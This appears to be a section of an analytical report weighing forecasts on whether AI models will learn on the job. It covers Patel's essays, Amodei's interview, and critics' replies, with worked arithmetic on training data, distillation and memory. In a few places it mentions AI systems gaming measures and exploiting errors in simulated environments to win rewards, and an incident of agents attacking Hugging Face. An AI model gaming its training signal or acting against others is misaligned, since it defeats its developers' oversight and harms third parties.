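The ingredients of Agent-2's training already exist. Developers were filtering synthetic data before the scenario appeared, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, citing DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Patel's December 2025 essay describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments for tasks such as browsing websites and making financial models in Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that developers spend billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. These written examples serve a similar purpose to the scenario's recordings of long tasks and cost a similar amount.

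Patel, however, argues that if developers expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to pay for so many separate skills in advance. He also points out that a model doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides to automate AI research. The spending therefore supports the scenario's account of how companies train their models, but it is evidence against those companies expecting human-like learning to follow soon.

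No leading general model is visibly updated every day. In late November 2026, Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, *AI #196*, reported that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so customers still receive improvements as numbered versions. But this shows only how companies release models. Agent-2 is an internal model, and a real company could also update an internal model every day while releasing versions only occasionally. Cursor's several updates a day are public evidence of such frequent updating, though only in programming.

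There is also no sign that agents generally improve through customers' work as quickly as an employee would. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a possibility for the coming year, forecasting that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model. An agent could do this with better notes alone, so even a success would be evidence for event B rather than for A or C.

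In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best model from the public for months, so it never collects data from customers' use of Agent-2 while that model is its best. The delay has been shorter in reality. In the discussion of the February grading, a reader estimated that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, and the authors agreed that the gap was small. Quicker release could favour learning from deployment, because it lets a company collect such data before a better model replaces the one in use.

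## Dwarkesh Patel's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 becomes a strong researcher without learning anything from customers. Dwarkesh Patel expects learning from customers' work to matter much more, because he thinks models will stay poor at most jobs until they can learn from doing them. The four statements he published on the subject between June 2025 and November 2026 concern different events, so they are not successive revisions of one forecast.

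### Even odds by 2032

In a June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay about his timelines, Patel listed the dates he would bet on at 50/50 odds. He chose 2032 for event B, AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand the job as well as a human editor would.

Patel based the test on over a hundred hours of building small tools with language models, for instance to tidy transcripts and pick clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still hired people, because the models did not improve with feedback. He guessed that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

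Patel had no detailed model behind his 2032 forecast. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, but noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. If the chance of success were the same every year, even odds by the end of 2032 would imply about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Patel's figure for 2027 was probably lower, since he found it hard to see how continuous learning could be achieved within a few years. Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028.

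Patel also expected event B to lead towards event C. Copies of a model could merge what they learn, which human employees cannot do, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, without better algorithms.

### Gradual progress in December 2025

Six months later, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in an essay that human-level continual learning might take "another 5 to 10 years", which means late 2030 to late 2035. That range includes his earlier date. He gave no probability. This was again mainly a forecast of event B.

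Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress but well short of human ability, and compared it to in-context learning, which developers were still improving five years after GPT-3.

The essay also contains a conditional forecast of event C. Patel wrote that continual learning would be the main driver of improvement after AGI, by which he meant AI that could automate about 95 per cent of knowledge work. He expected AGI within a decade or two. Beren Millidge had suggested to him that continual learning might work by having specialised agents do jobs and a central model distil, in batches, what they had learned.

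Patel expected diminishing returns from adding more agents. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. He suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of agents. For example, if every tenfold increase in agents cut the error rate by 20 per cent (an invented figure), going from a thousand agents to a million would leave 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the errors. A company with a huge number of users could therefore only partly make up for inefficient learning.

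### Work that nobody can replay

Patel made his fullest argument for learning from deployment in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay in June 2026. He began by asking why AI had improved much more slowly at using websites and office software than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an AI has used a computer correctly. If it was supposed to order an item, for example, someone can check whether the item arrives.

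Patel mentioned other possible causes, such as a shortage of training data showing people using computers, but emphasised that programming tasks are easy to replay. A developer cannot, however, send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of websites and programs, but this takes a lot of labour. He expected AI to start building good imitations itself, and computer use to improve quickly after that.

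No adequate simulation exists for other work. A founder cannot start the same company a thousand times, and a trader cannot repeat yesterday's market to see how it would have reacted to a different order. If a company fails after three years, its founder has made thousands of decisions and seen one outcome. Replays would help isolate the decision that mattered. Without them, the learner has to learn much more from each experience.

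Local knowledge creates a similar problem even when individual answers are easy to check. In his December essay, Patel described a biologist who had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a standard image classification task that they could easily train a model for. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a training system for every such small task would not be worthwhile. A human assistant would ask a colleague and get better with practice.

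The replay argument rules out teaching some skills by direct repetition, but models might still acquire them in another way. Law students learn from old cases and mock trials, and a model might likewise transfer what it learned in artificial tasks to a real court. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether such transfer works. Much of a job may also be replayable even if its final result is not, since experts can grade a hundred versions of a legal brief without holding a hundred trials. The argument is strongest for the parts that cannot be replayed, and nobody has a good estimate of how large those parts are.

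### Why weight updates need so much data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimated that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 100,000 times as much at 20 trillion tokens and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that size will close the gap. Patel used a standard formula to argue that it won't:

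L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (2022) put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term, A ÷ N^α, is β ÷ α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large with the same total error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far too small to close a 100,000-fold gap.

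This calculation is for a model that starts from random weights, but an agent starting a job has already had its general training. Patel answers that new skills are expensive to add even after that training, because companies hire hundreds of experts to provide examples for each one. This is good evidence of what it costs to make a skill reliable for every user, but weaker evidence of the minimum needed to teach a model one customer's preferences.

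The expense of teaching a model hardly matters for common skills. A company can teach it accounting once, at enormous cost, and spread that cost over billions of sessions. A lesson that helps only one office is used in too few sessions to spread the cost this way. Cursor's Tab avoids this problem by learning the same thing from all its users.

### How on-policy self-distillation works

In June 2026 Patel suggested that the main obstacle might be choosing a training objective to use after a useful session. His leading candidate was on-policy self-distillation.

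Suppose an agent edits interviews for a channel for a week. On Monday it cuts every silence, and the owner tells it to keep the pause before a guest answers a difficult question. By Friday it does this without a reminder, but only because Monday's conversation is still in its context. The training could then go as follows:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, keeps the week's context. The other, the student, does not.
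2. The student receives an interview and writes a list of edits. The method is "on-policy" because the student practises on its own output, including its own mistakes.
3. At each token in the list, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
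5. The developer repeats this with other interviews, until the student edits like the teacher without needing the context.

Imagine that the student has to choose between "cut" and "keep" for a pause. It gives "cut" a probability of 80 per cent and "keep" 20 per cent, while the teacher gives them 10 and 90 per cent. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.36

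At most other tokens, such as the "the" in "the pause", the week's context makes no difference, so the divergence between the two copies is close to zero and the weights barely change. Most of the update therefore concerns the decision that the owner's correction affected.

RL with a single reward would give the student much less information. If the owner rejected a list of 400 tokens, training would make the whole list less likely, including the good edits. It would take many more attempts to isolate the effect of cutting the pause. Somebody would also have to score each attempt, whereas self-distillation needs only the teacher's predictions.

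Copying the transcript has the opposite problem, because it provides a target at every token but most of them are useless. The model would learn to reproduce file names, greetings and the bad cuts it made on Monday. It might learn to recite the owner's instruction without following it. Changing the weights to fit all this material could also damage other abilities. Patel argues that employees improve by keeping a few useful lessons rather than memorising everything that happens at work.

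Self-distillation works less well when the student makes an error early in a task, because the teacher then has to assess work that is already going wrong, and the teacher's later predictions become less useful. Patel thinks a variant called Trajectory-Refined Distillation could fix this by having the teacher rewrite the work from the error onwards.

More fundamentally, the student can learn only what the teacher worked out during the session. Snorkel AI reports that the best systems reached a normalised gain of only about 25 per cent when Continual Learning Bench was launched. Keeping experience in context beat more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much for a third of the gain. If agents miss most of what they could learn from experience, even perfect distillation would preserve only the part they noticed. It would also preserve their mistakes, such as taking one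 complaint about a pause to mean that the owner disliked all cuts.

Cursor used a version of the technique to train Composer 2.5, but a week of half-explained preferences is much harder to distil than the short reminders used there. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought learning in the weights closer than people assume. Its conclusion depends on the techniques working at larger scale and on no other major obstacle appearing.

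### Practising in a simulated workplace

Even with a dense training signal, a model needs tasks to practise on, and one customer's week may provide only a few. Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that the model could create the rest. It would build RL environments that imitate the customer's work, practise in them and keep the resulting changes to its weights. EfficientZero does something similar when it plays simulated games between moves in a real one.

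The video agent might use the channel's viewing figures to build a simulated audience, then edit the same interview in fifty ways and reinforce the choices that kept the simulated viewers watching. Patel imagines that users of coding agents would have a "/dream" command alongside the existing "/compact", which uses a little computing power to summarize the session. The new command would use far more to build a simulation and train in it. Anthropic appeared to be preparing a feature called dreaming for Claude Code, but Patel guessed that it would mostly write notes.

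Patel had considered nearly the same idea in June 2025, when he imagined a model that turned general feedback into practice problems for itself. He said it sounded "really hard" and doubted that it would work across different kinds of tasks. By June 2026 he was more hopeful, but he still warned that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a board game.

This follows from his own replay argument. If expert developers cannot build a faithful imitation of an election, a model with a week's experience of one campaign probably cannot either. Dreaming looks more promising for something like a company's internal software, where the rules are fixed and the model can inspect them. In a simulation of people, the agent would learn to exploit any errors. For example, if the simulated audience liked loud openings, the agent would learn to make them even if the real audience disliked them.

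### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment below Patel's June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of it. But Patel had written that RL was not a "deliberate, adaptive process" like human learning, and Greenblatt saw no fundamental difference between the two.

Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either by judging for themselves or by hearing it from a colleague, and then changing their behaviour. An AI could do the same using RL, but it would currently do so less well because it learns less from each update and is worse at judging its own work, especially when training rewards it for finding flaws in that judgement. Greenblatt described both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that ordinary further training with some RL would probably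 solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned this into a convenient product.

Patel has since moved towards Greenblatt's view that human-like learning doesn't require a completely different kind of system. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. A year later he doubted that their architecture was the bottleneck and listed several methods that "oughta work".

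Even if the gap is a matter of degree, how long it lasts depends on how fast models improve. If models are a thousand times less sample-efficient than people, the low end of Patel's estimate, they would need about ten years to catch up if their efficiency doubled every year, or three if it rose tenfold every year. Greenblatt's argument is consistent with both rates. When another commenter asked him for evidence that RL was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that there was no great public evidence and inferred progress partly from companies' strong incentive to achieve it.

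Self-checking may be the harder problem in the jobs that concern Patel most. A programming agent can run tests, but an agent advising a political campaign may have only its own judgment of a speech until the votes are counted. Self-distillation removes the need to score every attempt, but the agent must still draw the right lesson from what happened.

Greenblatt also explained why event B could do much more than improve office assistants. He estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach about 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best humans, with as little computation as a brain, could therefore fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one training run. If it needed far more computation than a person to learn the same thing, the rise to superintelligence that Patel described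 might be slower.

### The picture of the end of 2027

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel described what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. In his scenario, RL before release has made agents competent enough to start real work. A user works with an agent for a full week, then gives it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, through self-distillation, dreaming or some method not yet known. The model gets better at tasks close to the ones it could already do, and the next round of work extends its abilities a little further.

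Patel wrote that by then experience from deployment would be "the main way that AI gets better". This is event C, which includes event A but not necessarily event B.

Patel's picture of models pooling the lessons of every job by the end of 2027 is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. He gave it no probability, said only that it "might" happen, and left the central technique open. Six months before the essay, he had placed human-level continual learning five to ten years away. In November he recalled that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, which would be a surprisingly long wait if he had expected such pooling by the end of 2027. But he described the result without hedging and gave the essay a confident title, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The essay shows that he took the date seriously as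 a possibility, but not that he thought it more likely than not.

The weekly thumbs up would also be a crude filter, because a customer might approve a week's work that showed several bad habits, and the model would learn those too. Many companies would refuse to let a shared model learn from confidential work.

### Automated AI research as another route

Patel (2026) sharply shortened his timeline on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

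The forecast implies event B, or something equally useful, by 2030, because expert work in many fields depends on what the expert has learned in a particular job. That is about two years earlier than 2032, the date for which Patel gave even odds. The forecast does not directly concern events A or C.

Progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI claimed that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel agreed with Toby Ord that there was very little evidence of AI coming up with powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. But he argued that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model more capable. He thought an AI could find a lot of improvements without a new theory by trying many combinations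 of existing ideas.

He also cited METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland's summary that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports two criticisms, that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Replayable practice also works best on well-specified tasks, so the finding is weak evidence of how well AI will learn a job.

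Patel still thinks that poor learning holds AI back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". In December 2025 he had doubted that automated researchers could solve this problem, but he now expected them to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He therefore expected generally capable AI within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

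GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 about six years later, in 2026. Six more years of ordinary progress from late 2026 would end in late 2032, the year in Patel's original bet. If research at the faster pace began at the end of 2027, it would make the same amount of progress by the end of 2028. This is close to the argument Kokotajlo made to Patel in June 2025.

In the same video, Patel answered an objection from Cindy Wu, who had written on X that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI cannot game. He replied that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That would test sample efficiency directly and give automated researchers a target. But a video game can be restarted immediately and provides a score, so a system could master it and still fail the video-editor test. Wu's objection therefore still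 applies to on-the-job learning.

The new route could also make event C less likely in the near term. If a model gains 20 points in a year with deployment data and 12 without it, the deployment share is 40 per cent. If automated research added 40 points in both cases, the gains would be 60 and 52, and the share would fall to 8 ÷ 60, or 13 per cent. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a similar, optimistic scenario, in which automated researchers invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person and need only a little real-world deployment to check that it works. Deployment might still become the main driver later, once such an algorithm let models learn much more from each job.

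## Anthropic's forecasts and the view that longer context is enough

Patel thinks models need weight updates before they can learn most jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a longer context might be enough. He also expects AI to match an experienced video editor sooner than Patel predicted in 2025. Because he thinks weight updates might not be needed, his forecasts are about event B, an agent that learns a job as well as a person, and could come true without event A. Neither he nor his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted event C in the statements below.

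### What Anthropic's people forecast

In mid-2025 Amodei said Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but as quoted, he did not say when it would be solved. Transformer dates the remark to August, while other accounts give July.

In December 2025, Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked at Google DeepMind, made a bolder prediction that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the statement to the No Priors podcast. The quote does not define "satisfying".

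In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei saw "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, that is, by February 2027 or 2028. By continual learning he meant a single model learning on the job, and one method he mentioned was simply making the context longer.

Patel also asked when he would be equally happy with a human editor and an AI one, after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei's hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was one to two years, or maybe one to three. That gives roughly even odds by early 2029 at the latest, close to Kokotajlo's forecast of the end of 2028 and about four years before Patel's forecast of 2032. Amodei was 95 to 99 per cent sure that it would happen within ten years.

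He expected the AI editor to arrive together with a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for a large number of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners, so his forecast about editing depends on his much broader forecast about AI.

The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have given a comparable date for continual learning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has forecast AGI fairly soon while listing unsolved research problems. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, found the forecast hard to justify because Hassabis did not seem sure that his list was complete. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck.

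### Why Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough

Amodei's main example was programming. He said a new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas Claude can read the code into its context and start work. He said unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage because the code records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Few other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that the example still shows a model getting from its context what a person would have learned on the job. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that whether longer context is enough depends on how much of a job's knowledge people have written down or could write down.

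Amodei argues that pretraining and RL give a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning then adapts the model to its current task. He described in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job, but pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought the two kinds of learning together might be enough for his "country of geniuses". Even if they left gaps, he expected them to produce trillions of dollars in revenue.

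He also suggested why models need so much more training data than people. A model starts with random weights, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so pretraining might have to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn. If so, comparing a model's trillions of training tokens with the words a child hears is partly unfair. But this explanation does not show that a model can learn through its context what a person learns from six months in an office.

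Patel pointed out that models get worse at using their context as it grows. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said developers may train a model on short contexts and then let customers use longer ones, so the solution is to train on longer ones too. Patel suspected that this would mean training on fewer examples with the same computing power.

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used Amodei's explanation against him. If practice with short contexts does not prepare a model for long ones, he asked, why would practice on office tasks prepare it to build a business? Patel admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. A model could fail on longer inputs for technical reasons and still transfer its skills to new kinds of work.

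### Other arguments that models can do without weight updates

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further than Amodei, writing that continued scaling would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current path of AI progress. He expected someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thought the result would be a new type of AI.

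The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought many of Patel's complaints had practical solutions. In his 2025 reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggested giving the model a curated set of Patel's earlier rewrites so it would not have to rediscover his style in every session. If a coding agent kept undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why the optimisation was there. As for the saxophone, he was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play it almost perfectly.

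The robot example shows that an AI can sometimes get a result without learning the skill as a person would. But somebody has to build the program or curate the examples. Patel wanted an assistant that improves from ordinary feedback, and an assistant that needs its manager to design a memory system for each task doesn't do that.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Mowshowitz bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks if people gave it as much attention over six months as they would give a new employee. He expected it to need copious notes and some continuing supervision. This is a lower standard than Patel's, since a customer could agree that the AI does most of the tasks and still prefer the human.

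He also asked what use learning on the fly would be if a new model replaced the old one every two months. Notes have an advantage here because a company can give them to the next model. Changes to the old model's weights may not carry over, as Cursor's switch to a different base model for Composer 2 showed.

Frequent replacement also helps simply because newer models are more capable. In June 2025 Patel rated models five out of ten at his podcast tasks. In February 2026 he told Amodei that they were perhaps seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript. They had improved because developers released better models, not because the models had learned from him. If a few more releases bring them to nine, he may hire fewer people even though the models still do not improve with his feedback.

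Researchers have also argued that learning in context is real learning. de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it qualifies mathematically, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it is given. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply to Patel defended RL, thought it very plausible that better continual learning would build on in-context learning. He suggested that models might reason and remember in numbers rather than words, but warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

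### How much memory six months of work would take

Patel's memory arithmetic is the most concrete test of the view that longer context is enough. As a model reads, it saves lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a store known as the KV cache, and uses them to predict later tokens.

Llama 3 70B, the model in Patel's example, has 80 layers, each of which saves 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes:

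80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 320 kilobytes per token

Training stores far less. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16) ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

A byte is 8 bits, so the ratio is:

(327,680 × 8) ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million

The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the cache becomes larger than the model after about 430,000 tokens. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) concludes from this kind of growth that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, argues that continual learning requires specialised models.

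How many tokens would six months in a job produce? In the interview, Patel suggested 10 million to 100 million. Video would need far more, because he estimates that one hour takes about a million tokens, and six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours. At Llama's rate, the memory would be:

| Experience kept in context | Tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A long context window in 2026 | 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
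| Six months, low estimate | 10 million | 3.2 terabytes |
| Six months, high estimate | 100 million | 32 terabytes |
| Six months of continuous video | 1 billion | 320 terabytes |

A widely used type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 32 terabytes for a single AI employee would take 400 chips. Cheaper storage could hold the same data, but the model has to read it constantly, and moving it between storage and the chips would slow the work.

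The 35-million-fold difference is in storage space rather than useful knowledge, so it is weaker evidence against the context view than it looks. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. The cache uses 2.6 million bits for the same token, mostly to record how it relates to the surrounding text, and much of that is probably redundant. The training figure of 0.075 bits is biased low, because it is an average across many documents that repeat the same facts.

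The arithmetic is much more decisive for event C. If a million customers each produced a million tokens, a shared context would take up about 320 petabytes, and the model would have to search all of it for every answer. An agent might learn one job through context, but a company that wants its general model to learn from all its customers has to put the lessons into the weights or keep only a tiny part of them as text.

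### What longer and compressed contexts change

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year. At that rate, going from 1 million to 100 million tokens would take about 16 months. Patel told Amodei that contexts grew from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. The growth through 2023 was about fourfold a year, and at that rate the same increase to 100 million would take more than three years. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens in 2024, and in early 2026 several companies were still offering 1 to 2 million, according to Transformer, though models may have become better at using the tokens in their context.

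Compression could reduce the need for longer contexts. If a model kept one tenth of the cache without losing anything important, the low estimate for six months would shrink from 3.2 terabytes to 320 gigabytes, about as much as a million tokens need now. But, as with Patel's summarised coding session, it is hard to know what will turn out to be important.

NVIDIA has described a more ambitious method called TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training). The model trains on the text as it reads and stores what it learns in some of its weights, instead of saving every token in a growing cache. The researchers tested models with 3 billion parameters and reported that it was the first method to show promise on both accuracy and speed as the context grew. They suggested that a basic solution to long context might arrive in 2026. But their models were tiny by 2026 standards, and predicting text well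 over a long document is much easier than learning a job.

TTT-E2E also makes it harder to say which side is right. It handles a long context by updating the model's weights, which supports Patel's view that a growing cache is the wrong place to store experience. But the updates apply only to a single session, so the method would not meet his definition of continual learning unless the developer kept them.

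Price is another constraint. An agent typically takes many small steps and re-reads its whole context at each one. Parekh reports in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, cut the price of re-reading saved context by 75 per cent, to 25 cents per million tokens. At that price, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day with a million tokens of context would cost $250 a day in re-reading, down from $1,000. With 100 million tokens, it would cost $25,000 a day, far more than a human editor. In practice the agent would search its records and read only the relevant ones, but it would then have to recognise what is relevant.

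Patel's deeper objection is that saving everything might be undesirable even if it were free, because compressing experience helps people generalise. He mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. This analogy is weak evidence about language models, which already generalise from examples in their context. But it suggests testing whether an agent with six months of records makes better decisions in new situations or only finds old facts more easily.

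### Whether Douglas's forecast came true

Douglas's forecast runs to the end of 2026. On a strict reading, a satisfying solution would be a generally available model that updates its weights from experience on the job, keeps the improvement and does not lose earlier abilities. On a looser reading, any mechanism would count, as long as an agent keeps getting better at a particular job and customers no longer see failure to learn as a serious problem.

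On the public record, the strict version of the forecast has failed. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, describes continual learning as still "entirely explicit", meaning that software stores text files and adds them to the agent's context when they seem relevant. The essay treats nightly updates to a model's weights as a future goal.

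Anthropic still appears to build separate generations of models. It postponed pretraining of its next flagship Claude from November to January 2027, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). Amodei also called for mandatory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations. This is weaker evidence, because a company could update an existing model daily while preparing a new one.

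Specialised products come closer. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory collects feedback on how an openly available model performs at a customer's work and uses it to retrain the model. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Like Cursor's Composer, this retraining is event A within particular kinds of work. Douglas might reasonably count it as progress, but it does not enable a general model to learn whatever job it is doing.

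The loose version of the forecast is closer to correct, but it probably failed too. The experiments with simulated customers and coding tasks showed that agents benefit from saved experience. But Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant details, for example by linking a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. The best fixed-weight system on *Continual Learning Exam* completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still described humans as better than AI at continual learning, and in November Patel said that GPT-6 could not be his video editor.

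Chatbots already saved notes about their users when Douglas spoke. If his forecast were read even more loosely, to count any lasting benefit from memory, he would have been predicting something that had already happened.

### Whether it became clear that context is enough

In February 2026 Mowshowitz forecast that it would be clear within the year that models could learn on the job without weight updates. His deadline is the same as Douglas's if he meant the calendar year, or February 2027 if he meant twelve months.

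So far the forecast looks wrong, mainly because the matter is not yet "clear". Patel published his fullest argument for weight updates four months later, and researchers still commonly describe continual learning as a missing ability. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July, notes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which suggests that Mowshowitz's approach is popular. Its popularity does not show that it works for a six-month job, and nobody seems to have published a test that long.

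The weaker claim, that AI can be very useful without learning on the job, has much better support. Claude Code became widely used with fixed weights. It is harder to judge how much of the remaining limits is due to poor learning, because many companies have barely tried AI. Amodei told Patel that slow adoption was a real constraint, while Patel called it an excuse people make when a model cannot do something. In November 2026, *AI #193* quoted Samuel Hammond as saying that only about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had adopted AI, and that they were spending very little. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he sometimes came across Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents. Both remarks support Amodei on adoption, but a company that has never used an agent provides no evidence about whether the agent could learn its work.

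### What insiders can see and what they stand to gain

Amodei and Douglas can see experiments, unreleased models and customer complaints that outsiders cannot. Amodei told Patel that there were several ideas for solving continual learning, but described only longer context in any detail. Anthropic could also have a working method that it has chosen not to release. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, notes that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single model that does not change. A cautious company might therefore hold back a model that keeps learning, and Douglas's forecast could be more accurate for Anthropic's internal models than outsiders can tell.

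Amodei's dates have not always been accurate, despite his inside knowledge. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and for many of its customers. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about continual learning, said the prediction was "still clearly wrong", and the critic of Hassabis doubted that it had come true even at Anthropic. They disagree partly about whether Amodei meant his own company or the whole industry. People could similarly disagree about what Douglas meant by "satisfying".

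Impressions from inside a company can also mislead. Patel cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 per cent less done. Amodei answered that commercial pressure left Anthropic no room for such a mistake, and that the company saw the results in its model launches. His evidence about complaints has another weakness, because people who gave up on Claude Code because it did not learn may have stopped complaining.

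Anthropic also benefits financially if customers believe that a long context can replace on-the-job learning, because it sells access to models with fixed weights and charges by the token. Companies like Trajectory and Baseten benefit if customers believe instead that they each need a model trained on their own work. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, and forecasts of rapid progress may attract investors.

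Amodei said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for tenfold annual growth and the growth came a year late. Mowshowitz thought Amodei sounded more confident than his business decisions suggested. Amodei explained that he was more sure how quickly the technology would improve than how quickly revenue would follow, so Anthropic's cautious spending is weak evidence of when he expects models to learn on the job.

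## Researchers who think a new learning method is needed

Amodei thinks existing training methods and a longer context may be enough for an AI to learn a job. Several prominent researchers think something more is needed, and most of those who give dates expect the change later than he does. These researchers disagree about how much of today's technology would need to be replaced.

### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

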